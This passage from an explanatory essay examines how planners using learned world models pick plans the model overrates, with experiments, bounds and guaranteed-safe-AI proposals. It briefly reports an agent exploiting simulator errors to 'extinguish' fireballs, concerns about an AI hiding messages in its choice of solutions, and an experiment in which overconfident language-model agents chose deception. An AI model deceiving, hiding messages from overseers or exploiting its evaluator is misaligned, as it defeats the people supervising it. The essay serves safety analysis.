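6. After 30 rounds, it takes the average of the last 30 sequences as its plan.
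7. The agent carries out all or part of the plan, takes a new image and plans again.

The selection effect arises when the planner keeps the 30 best-scoring sequences. Some are good plans, but others are kept only because of errors in the model's predictions. If all 300 were equally good and their errors were independent and normal, the 30 kept would look better than they are by about 1.75 standard deviations on average.

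The next round starts from those survivors. The model tends to make similar errors on similar plans, so the new sequences' scores contain some of the errors that made the old ones look good. The search can therefore move step by step towards plans that the model scores too highly.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived a bound on the loss from selecting a plan from a fixed list of *N*. On average, the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the lowest true cost on the list by at most 2σ√(2 log *N*), where σ measures how much the errors vary between plans. CEM changes its list as it searches, so they treat the bound as a prediction to test rather than a guarantee.

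### Overestimated actions in Q-learning

Computer scientists met the problem decades earlier in Q-learning, a method that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action. It stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. When the agent receives a reward *r* and reaches a new state *s*′, the method moves that estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

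where γ is a discount on future rewards. The maximum tends to pick an action whose value is too high. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main reason why Q-learning failed when it relied on approximate values, and worked out conditions under which to expect failure.

Suppose a state offers ten equally good actions, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 1.39 to the estimate for the action that led to this state. The inflated value then affects earlier choices, as in a decision tree. If every state were like this one and errors of the same size kept appearing, the average estimate would end up almost 14 too high.

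As a remedy, van Hasselt (2010) proposed in *Double Q-learning* to keep two separate estimates, one for choosing the action and the other for valuing it. That way, an error that helped an action get chosen does not also inflate its score.

The double method can make the value too low instead. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The higher of two ordinary estimates averages 1.20. The double method averages 0.76, because the first estimate picks the worse action 24 percent of the time. The second estimate is correct on average for the chosen action, but too low for the value of the best action, which is what Q-learning needs.

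Later versions for neural networks separate the two estimates less completely. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) explains that Double DQN trains only one value function and uses a time-delayed copy of it as the second estimator. The copy probably shares many of the original's errors, so some overestimation can remain.

Planners can inherit overestimation from a learned value when they use it for everything after the last predicted step. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) compared the value estimates of one such planner, TD-MPC2, with average returns over 100 episodes. The estimates were persistently too high, especially on complex tasks with many possible movements.

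### Learning to beat the simulator

An agent can also train inside a world model and then act without planning. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a world model on a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player has to survive incoming fireballs. A search algorithm then looked for a controller that survived as long as possible inside the model. One agent learned to extinguish the fireballs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, notes that nobody can do this in the real game.

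Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, so that a trick relying on one particular error would work less often. An agent trained this way survived for an average of 918 time steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counted as success. The longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018), gives 959 steps in the model and 1,092 ± 556 over 100 real games.

The agent did better than forecast, but this doesn't mean the model was accurate. The added randomness made the learned game harder than the real one, which probably lowered the forecast by more than selection raised it.

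### Penalties for uncertainty

Adding randomness everywhere also makes the reliable parts of a model less useful. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a more targeted correction for agents that learn from recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where *r* is the predicted reward, *u* measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one action has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, while another has a predicted reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 1. If λ is 1, their scores are 6 and 7, so the better-understood action wins. If λ is 0.5, they are 8 and 7.5, and the uncertain one wins.

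Unlike shrinkage, the penalty lowers every uncertain estimate, even one that is already below average. MOPO guarantees that the agent will do about as well as the best behaviour that stays where uncertainty is low, provided that *u* reflects the model's true errors. Programmers usually estimate *u* by training several models on the same data and measuring how much they disagree, but this misses errors that all the models share.

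MOPO uses the penalty to train a policy, which is a fixed rule for choosing actions. A planner can apply a similar penalty to each plan it scores.

### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round of search. On the simulated task Wall, 56 percent of plans reached the goal after 11 rounds but only 39 percent after 30, although the predicted cost kept falling. The table shows success rates on Wall and two other simulated tasks. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube, and in TwoRoom, an agent goes from one room to another. The Cube and TwoRoom experiments use LeWM, a different world model from the one used for Wall.

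| Task | Best of the first 30 rounds | After 30 rounds | After 60 rounds | After 30 rounds with three times as many plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 28% | 45% |
| Cube | 68% | 64% | 64% | 59% |
| TwoRoom | 80% | 77% | 75% | 76% |

Only Wall shows a large decline. The results in the first column are also somewhat optimistic, because they come from the round that did best on the test problems. When Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point on separate problems, early stopping gave no improvement on TwoRoom, but the result for Wall stayed at 56 percent.

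They also measured the share of problems that the planner solved in some round but failed with its final plan. This share was between 14 and 68 percent in seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8 percent in the other six. The measure exaggerates the harm from long searches because it includes every failed problem that the planner had solved in any of 30 rounds. On Cube, the share was 16 percent, though overall success fell by only 4 percentage points from its peak.

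Much of the trouble on Wall came from a fault in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the stored positions, so the model underestimated how far each action would move the agent. Long searches found plans with oversized actions that exploited this error. After the researchers corrected the positions and retrained the model, the success rate after 30 rounds rose to 82 percent.

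They also tried to fix the planner without correcting the data. A penalty for disagreement among five predictors raised success from 39 to 61 percent. Success reached 76 percent with another check, which uses a small network to infer the actions that would produce the predicted movement and penalises plans whose actions don't match. This catches inconsistent predictions even if several models would make the same ones.

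### How much of the gap comes from searching

In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Their baseline planner uses gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the actions to lower the predicted distance to the target. After 0, 10, 30 and 90 adjustments, the robot's actual squared distance from its target, measured in the model's own representation, averaged 25.3, 23.0, 22.8 and 23.4. The gap between actual and predicted distance rose from 8.6 to 16.7 during the search. After the first ten adjustments, the predicted distance kept falling but the actual distance hardly changed.

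For comparison, they also tested plans that did not come from the search. Some were recorded actions, and others were action sequences from a network trained to propose ways of reaching a goal. They then used the model to choose among eight candidates of each kind.

| Source of the eight plans | Average gap between actual and predicted distance | How often the model chose the best plan | Actual distance with the chosen plan |
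|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 1.9 | 27% | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 1.2 | 22% | 23.0 |
| Gradient search | 17.4 | 12% | 24.3 |

A general bias would affect the recorded actions too, but their gap was small, so most of the gap for searched plans seems to come from the search. Some of it may arise because searched plans are less like the training data, and the model could be less accurate on them even without selection. The model was also no better at picking the best of eight searched plans than random choice, which would succeed 12.5 percent of the time.

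Yet the searched plans brought the robot closer to its target than the recorded actions did. The model predicted the recorded actions more accurately, but nobody had chosen them for this target. Liu and colleagues instead started from the learned proposals and made only five small adjustments, which raised the success rate from 67.6 to 89.1 percent with about a twenty-sixth of the computation.

Restricting the search in other ways may also help. *Mind the Gap* (2026) studied a planner that searches over compressed descriptions of several actions at once, and kept the planner's search close to descriptions that recorded actions could have produced.

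### When more search helps

A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested this on Push-T, where a simulated pusher has to move a T-shaped block into position. Using CEM and the JEPA-WM world model, the planner succeeded in 12.5 percent of trials with 5 rounds of 64 plans and in 67.4 percent with 30 rounds of 300 plans. With the larger search, the share of trials with at least one successful plan in the final round rose from 26.4 to 68.8 percent.

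After the larger search, the plan with the best score succeeded 66.7 percent of the time, the same rate as a plan picked at random from the final round. The search had used the scores to find a good group of plans, but the scores did not help in choosing among them.

Jia and colleagues looked for a way to tell when more search would help. For each failed task, they checked the predicted cost of a plan they knew would work. If it was lower than the predicted cost of every plan CEM had tried, the planner would have chosen the working plan if it had found it. They call this a search failure. Otherwise, the model's predicted cost was too low for a bad plan or too high for the working one, which they call a scoring failure.

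With DINO-WM on Push-T, 29 of 34 failures were search failures. On Metaworld, a collection of robot-arm tasks, all 67 were scoring failures. Jia and colleagues then made the search four times larger:

| Task and model | Successes with the normal search | Successes with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T, DINO-WM | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Push-T, JEPA-WM | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
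| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

The results for DINO-WM fit the diagnosis. The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks without producing more successes. JEPA-WM's improvement on Metaworld does not fit the diagnosis, but it could be due to chance.

When DINO-WM's plan with the lowest predicted cost failed on Metaworld, its actual cost was typically 2.3 times the prediction. This figure excludes successful plans, so the average gap over all plans was probably smaller.

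Because the two tasks differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the model, Jia and colleagues kept Push-T the same and made the model worse by storing its numbers less precisely. For DINO-WM, scoring failures rose from 22 percent of all failures at full precision to 80 percent at 6 bits and 91 percent at 4 bits. This is good evidence that model errors, not just the difficulty of the task, determine which kind of failure dominates.

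Even a perfect model doesn't guarantee a good plan. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned model with the simulator's true rules and kept the same limited CEM search. Results barely improved, and on one task they got worse.

### Gaps that hardly depend on the search

*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that use gradients, random sampling or both, in tests that included a simulated navigation task called PointGoal1. Plans made 10 steps ahead returned 2.05 to 2.19 less than predicted, and plans made 30 steps ahead returned 2.41 to 2.56 less. The gaps were similar across planners, which suggests that gradient search was not especially good at finding the model's errors.

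Most of this gap probably comes from bias in the learned value that the planners add for the period after the last predicted step. The training method is designed to set that value towards the high end of possible returns. However, every planner in the comparison chose its plans by their predicted scores, so the similar gaps don't rule out a selection effect that they all share.

The gap between predicted and actual returns can also be small. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared the two on Acrobot Swingup, where the task is to swing up a two-part pendulum, and found the differences "quite small". It attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and planning again at every step. The test covered ten episodes for each of three training runs on one fairly simple task.

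### Errors in the reward

A planner can correctly predict an action's result but misestimate how good that result is. To isolate this problem, *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) mostly lets planners use the true simulator but gives them a reward function learned from people's choices between pairs of video clips. The planner draws 256 plans and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted rewards. A "harder" search puts more of the weight on the top plans.

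In one task, opening a drawer, the planner started from a policy that succeeded in all ten runs. With a reward function trained on 300 human comparisons, hard search failed in all 20 runs. With the true reward, the same search raised the average return from 898 to 1,090.

The learned reward predicted 97 percent of the human choices held back for testing. But the people had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call, and the planner had to rank plans that were just as close. In a comparison that used the correct order for every pair, hard search opened the drawer in six of ten runs.

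Bakshi and Bose also worked out how much a planner could lose in the worst case. If it spreads its weight equally over the best *k* of *N* plans, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the true gain can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N}{k}-1}.$$

For the single best of 256 plans, the limit on the overestimate is about 16σ, a worst case that occurs when almost all the error falls on the chosen plan. Independent normal errors would produce an average overestimate of only 2.8σ. Averaging the best 64 plans lowers the limit to 1.7σ but also gives weight to plans with lower scores.

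The problem remained when the planner also used a learned model of movement. On the drawer task, hard search with the true reward still scored 1,013, better than the starting policy. With a reward learned from 500 computer-generated comparisons, the return fell from 842 to 650 as the search became harder. In this experiment, errors in the reward lowered the return more than errors in predicting movement did.

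Disagreement among several learned rewards underestimated the spread of their errors by a factor of up to 2.8. Testing the reward on the planner's own proposals was more useful. Bakshi and Bose ranked 100 pairs of these proposals by their true returns and used the rankings to decide how hard to search. On the drawer task and one other, the planner then succeeded in every run and kept 86 to 94 percent of the starting policy's return. A real robot's owner would not know the true returns and would have to ask people to rank the pairs. When the same person supplied both the training labels and the ranking, the method opened the drawer in only five of ten runs.

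### Replanning and real robots

Planning again after each action limits how long an agent follows a bad plan. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze task, replanning raised success from 77.1 to 91.0 percent. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) reports a smaller gain, from 23 to 30 percent, with a planner that looked five steps ahead. The gain was small because plans that short were hard to compare when the target was far away.

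Replanning works best when mistakes are reversible. An agent that stops on the wrong side of a wall can turn round, but a robot that drops something fragile cannot undo the damage. Almost all of these experiments took place in simulators, where a failure requires little more than a restart.

Some experiments have used real robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used MOPO's penalty to train robot policies. In *Back on Track* (2026), a robot used a world model to correct its actions when a monitor detected trouble. It succeeded more often with the corrections than without them, even though planning left it time for 20 percent fewer steps.

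Learned models can therefore be useful outside a simulator, but a higher success rate doesn't measure how far the chosen plans fell short of their forecasts. Measuring the selection effect also requires running plans that the planner rejected. Jia and colleagues ran 115,200 candidate plans in simulation for one part of their study. Running that many on a real robot would be slow and possibly destructive.

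## Which lessons carry over to planners that use a world model

The proof of the optimizer's curse doesn't depend on rivals, optimism or faulty reasoning, so it applies to software as well as to people. Smith and Winkler remarked that other processes based on optimization work much like decision analysis. The proof does assume unbiased estimates and a fixed list of options, whereas a learned model may be biased and a planner often builds its list as it searches. The curse should still appear, because a search that keeps the options with high scores tends to keep those it has overestimated.

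### What carries over

A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the plan that a planner chooses with it. Jia and colleagues point out that a model trained to predict what will happen may not rank actions correctly. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe.

*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a simulated agent that had to head for an active goal and avoid an inactive one. The researchers added noise to the quantity the model used to tell the goals apart. The agent succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes, walked into a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8. The model's total prediction error did not reflect this variation.

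Noisier plans, like noisier projects, should be discounted more, but it is hard to know which plans are noisy. Tian and colleagues tested several measures for telling failed plans from successful ones. Given one of each, the predicted cost identified the failure 51 percent of the time on the Wall task and 55 percent on Cube, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The best of the other measures based on the model's predictions reached 56 and 63 percent. The search had already made the predictions for bad plans look realistic. On Wall, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted end point as close to the training data as a real image would be.

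An evaluation that wasn't used to make a choice gives a fairer forecast of how that choice will turn out. The double estimator in Q-learning uses the same idea. A planner could get such an evaluation from a detailed simulator, a trial run or a second model trained on separate data, since one trained on the same data may have learned the same mistakes.

### Longer lists and rare faults

A firm may compare ten projects, while a planner can score a million plans. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, the expected overestimate rises only from 1.5 with ten options to 4.9 with a million.

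The longer list also contains better plans. If the true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the plan chosen from ten is worth 1.1 on average, and the plan chosen from a million is worth 3.4. The score of the plan chosen from a million is also 3.4 too high on average, so the longer search leads to a better result but more disappointment.

Rare, large faults are more dangerous than normal errors. Suppose the true values of the plans again have a standard deviation of 1, and a model scores 99.99 percent of the plans exactly right. The remaining plans are no better or worse on average, but the model adds 10 to their scores.

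| Plans scored | Chance that at least one is faulty | Average true value of the chosen plan | The same with a faultless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 2.5 | 4.9 |

A million candidates include about 100 faulty ones. The best of these scores about 12.5 and the best correct plan about 4.9, so the planner practically always picks a faulty plan. The results improve again at the bottom of the table only because the planner can choose the best of many faulty plans. If every faulty plan were truly worth −5 and the model scored each at 10, a longer search would make the planner more likely to pick a plan worth −5.

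The size of the fault matters as much as its frequency. With a million candidates, a fault that added 1 to the score would put a faulty plan first less than 1 percent of the time, while one that added 2.4 would do so about half the time.

Testing the model on a thousand random plans would probably miss the problem, because there is a 90 percent chance that none of them would be faulty. The first plan that the planner chose from a million would expose the fault, so engineers should also test the model on plans that the planner chooses.

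### Searching towards the errors

A planner can change a plan slightly and keep the change if the score rises, whereas companies in a lease sale bid on a fixed set of tracts that they cannot alter to get better seismic data. Adjusting plans this way can make the overestimate of the chosen plan's value much worse, and the number of plans scored is then a poor guide to its size.

Suppose a plan consists of 50 choices between two actions, and all plans are equally good. For each choice, the model overrates one action by 1 and underrates the other by 1. The errors in a random plan cancel on average, but the highest-scoring of a million random plans looks about 33 better than it is. Suppose instead that a planner starts with one random plan, tries switching each choice in turn and keeps the switches that raise the score. After scoring only 51 plans, it ends with the most overrated plan, which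 looks 50 better than it is.

When the differences in score are real, the same method finds good actions just as quickly, which is why people use it. It doesn't always find more errors than random sampling, as the similar gaps for different planners in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* suggest.

*Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a guarantee for planners that search over compressed descriptions of short action sequences. On the planner's first candidates, the model's error is at most its error on the training examples plus a penalty for how much the two groups differ. The guarantee covers a single prediction step, and it no longer applies directly once the planner starts using the scores to adjust its search.

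One way to keep a planner near its training data is to forbid unusual actions. When Tian and colleagues limited every action to the range in that data, success rose from 39 to 52 percent on Wall but fell from 64 to 61 percent on Cube and from 77 to 70 percent on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3 percent of the actions had been outside the range before the limit, and many of the failed plans combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

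### Errors that repeat, spread and grow

A company that doubts its estimate of a tract can ask another geologist, whose errors will be at least partly different. A trained model's error is a fixed function of its input, so running the model again doesn't reduce it. If the model includes randomness, averaging repeated runs reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose a plan is worth 6, and a model's predictions for it average 10 with a standard deviation of 3. The average of 100 runs will be close to 10, with a standard error of 0.3, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

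A fixed error also recurs whenever the same situation does. This is bad for a robot that repeats one task all day, but it lets engineers reproduce the fault and check whether they have corrected it.

If all the candidate plans pass through the same faulty prediction, they share its error, which reduces the selection effect. For 1,000 plans whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the expected overestimate is 1.0, compared with 3.2 if the errors were independent. Four plans with independent errors would have about the same expected overestimate as the 1,000 correlated ones.

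Shared errors do more harm when only some of the plans have them. Suppose half of a delivery robot's possible routes cross a closed bridge, and the model predicts that crossing it will save 20 minutes. The top-ranked routes may then all use the bridge, so the runners-up would be useless as backups. By contrast, a firm whose best project fails can turn to another whose estimate has separate errors.

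Errors can also compound, because each step of a prediction starts from the result of the last. If every step adds an error of 1 and enlarges the existing error by 10 percent, the total is 15.9 after 10 steps and 164 after 30. But some systems dampen errors, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. If each step halves the existing error before adding 1, the total never exceeds 2. Long plans therefore need a much larger discount in some systems than in others.

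### Auction lessons without a counterpart

A planner doesn't need the strategic part of bid shading, because it has no rivals and doesn't pay a seller more when it overrates a plan. In the uniform auction example, it would need something like the 7.2 that corrected the bidder's estimate, but not the further 4.8 that the bidder kept as profit. Software that bids in auctions is an exception, and it can suffer from both curses.

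Planners also lack anything like the bankruptcies that remove bad bidders from laboratory auctions. A planner with a poor model keeps choosing plans until somebody compares its results with its predictions. Within a search, selection even tends to favor overrated plans.

A uniform discount can give a firm a more realistic budget, but it is less useful to a planner. In the rare-fault example, cutting every score by 30 percent lowers the best faulty plan from 12.5 to 8.8 and the best correct one from 4.9 to 3.4, so the planner still chooses the faulty plan. A uniform cut changes the planner's choice only if the planner has a fixed alternative, such as standing still or asking a person for help.

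A discount changes the ranking of plans only if it is larger for some plans than for others. Tian and colleagues penalized plans whose actions did not match the predicted movement. With the JEPA-WM model, this penalty raised the success rate of MPPI, another planner based on random sampling, from 56 to 94 percent. It added at most about 3 percent to planning time on the models where they measured this.

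### Disappointment and harm

A planner can overrate a plan and still make the right choice. Suppose it predicts that one route will take 40 minutes and another 50, but they actually take 55 and 60. It chooses the first route, which is still the faster one, and arrives 15 minutes later than predicted. The owner can allow extra time for this.

Safety is different, because a dangerous plan is unacceptable even if it scores better than the alternatives. Suppose a program removes every plan that its model predicts to be dangerous and picks the fastest of the rest. If 10,000 of a million plans are dangerous and the program removes 99 percent of them, the 100 it misses make up about one in 10,000 of the remaining plans. A plan picked at random from those would almost certainly be safe.

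But dangerous plans may be fast because they cut corners. If the 100 missed plans are faster than all the safe ones, the program will pick a dangerous plan every time. Its speed predictions may still be accurate, in which case a post-audit of arrival times would find nothing wrong.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. In this design, a world model describes the effects of a system's actions, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of it failing to do so is below some bound.

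The guarantee is relative to the world model, so it assumes that the model covers every future effect relevant to safety. Where possible, the model should also overstate the range of things that could happen. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of model errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy with a proof of safety over *n* steps will be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

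$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For an ε of 0.0001, this is 99 percent over 100 steps, 90 percent over 1,000 and 37 percent over 10,000.

The optimizer's curse affects how engineers can measure ε. The value has to hold for the plan the system chooses, and an error rate measured on ordinary plans may be far too low for that plan. In the rare-fault example, the model is wrong about one plan in 10,000 overall but about nearly every plan the planner chooses. A verifier could prove such a plan safe relative to the model, but the plan would be no safer in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly warn that safety specifications may need to be highly accurate when a system is good at planning.

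A guarantee can remain valid after the search if it holds for every plan instead of most plans. Nora Ammann, one of the paper's authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact for this. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, which can be true for every plan. But cautious models also reject good options. In one of her examples, a rule against any virus with a protein that could help it enter human cells would exclude some useful gene therapies.

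Ammann also suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only one that meets the specification. She intends this to stop an AI system from hiding messages in its choice of solution, but it would also leave a planner with no alternatives to choose from. However, many practical tasks have more than one acceptable solution. She also mentions a weaker version that only limits how much choice the system has.

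Some commenters on the post doubted that anyone could build such models for complex settings. One called the claim that useful models were feasible "risible", and another asked how anybody would produce one for human psychology. Ammann thinks the approach suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and does not consider it promising for chatbots.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives a different kind of limit, which applies to every action a system might consider. The system keeps a set of theories about the world and uses Bayes' rule to calculate each one's probability given the data. For a proposed action, it multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm under that theory. It then takes the theory with the highest product and uses that theory's chance of harm as the limit.

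| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 20% | 0.060 |
| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.050 |

In this invented example, theory B has the highest product, so the limit is 20 percent. The average chance of harm, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is only 11.6 percent.

To prove this, let *P* be a theory's probability and *h* its chance of harm, with subscript *c* for the theory the system selects and *t* for the true one. The system selects the theory with the highest product *Ph*, so *P*<sub>c</sub>*h*<sub>c</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>t</sub>*h*<sub>t</sub>. With enough independent data, the true theory becomes the most probable, so *P*<sub>t</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>c</sub>. Together these imply *h*<sub>c</sub> ≥ *h*<sub>t</sub>, so the limit is at least as high as the true risk.

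The argument doesn't depend on how the system found the action, so a longer search cannot find an exception. But the set has to include the true theory, and there has to be enough data to make that theory the most probable. If theory C were true in the example, the real risk would be 50 percent and the limit would be wrong. Bengio and colleagues also list imperfect probability estimates as an open problem. With such estimates, a planner might again find the actions whose risk the system underestimates most.

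*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for not covering cases where every model available to the system is wrong. A policy could then pass verification and still be catastrophic, and more data might not help. In the paper's example, an agent earns 10 by being honest. Deception earns 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if detected, so it is the better choice only if the chance of detection is below 45 percent. An agent whose model cannot represent a chance of detection above 10 percent will keep deceiving, however often it is detected.

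One experiment tested models from six language model families, using prompts to set the range of risks each would consider. The overconfident agents chose deception nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain. Because the prompts imposed the overconfidence, the experiment is better evidence of its effects than of how often trained systems become overconfident.

### Gathering data, replanning and checking

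Unlike an oil company with a new lease, an agent can often see within seconds whether a plan is working. If it tries an overrated plan and the plan fails, it can use the result to correct its model. Underestimates are harder to correct, because the agent never tries the plans it underrates. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which an agent's actions produce data that keep confirming its mistaken model.

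An agent can also follow a plan briefly and then reconsider. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for signs that the world model is inaccurate and switching to a trustworthy backup system if they appear. In a version Ammann describes, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, not that the main controller will always be safe.

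If the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, and the monitor and backup deal with 99 percent of those errors, the chance of getting safely through 10,000 steps rises from 37 to 99 percent. This assumes that the planner's search doesn't favour the errors that the monitor misses. Monitoring would be useful even if the guarantee were real, though one of Ammann's critics argued otherwise, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring helps to show whether it is.

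A planner can also check one chosen plan much more carefully than it could check every candidate. If a detailed simulation takes a minute, simulating a million plans one after another would take nearly two years. In the rare-fault example, the planner would reject its first choice after an accurate simulation. It could then work down its list, and in less than two hours it would reject about 100 faulty plans and reach a correct one.

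That procedure is risky if the simulation sometimes makes mistakes. If it wrongly passes 1 percent of faulty plans, independently of one another, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the hundred will get through. A planner that tries plans until one passes is also selecting for the simulation's errors. It is safer to treat the first failure as evidence against the model and correct the model before searching again.
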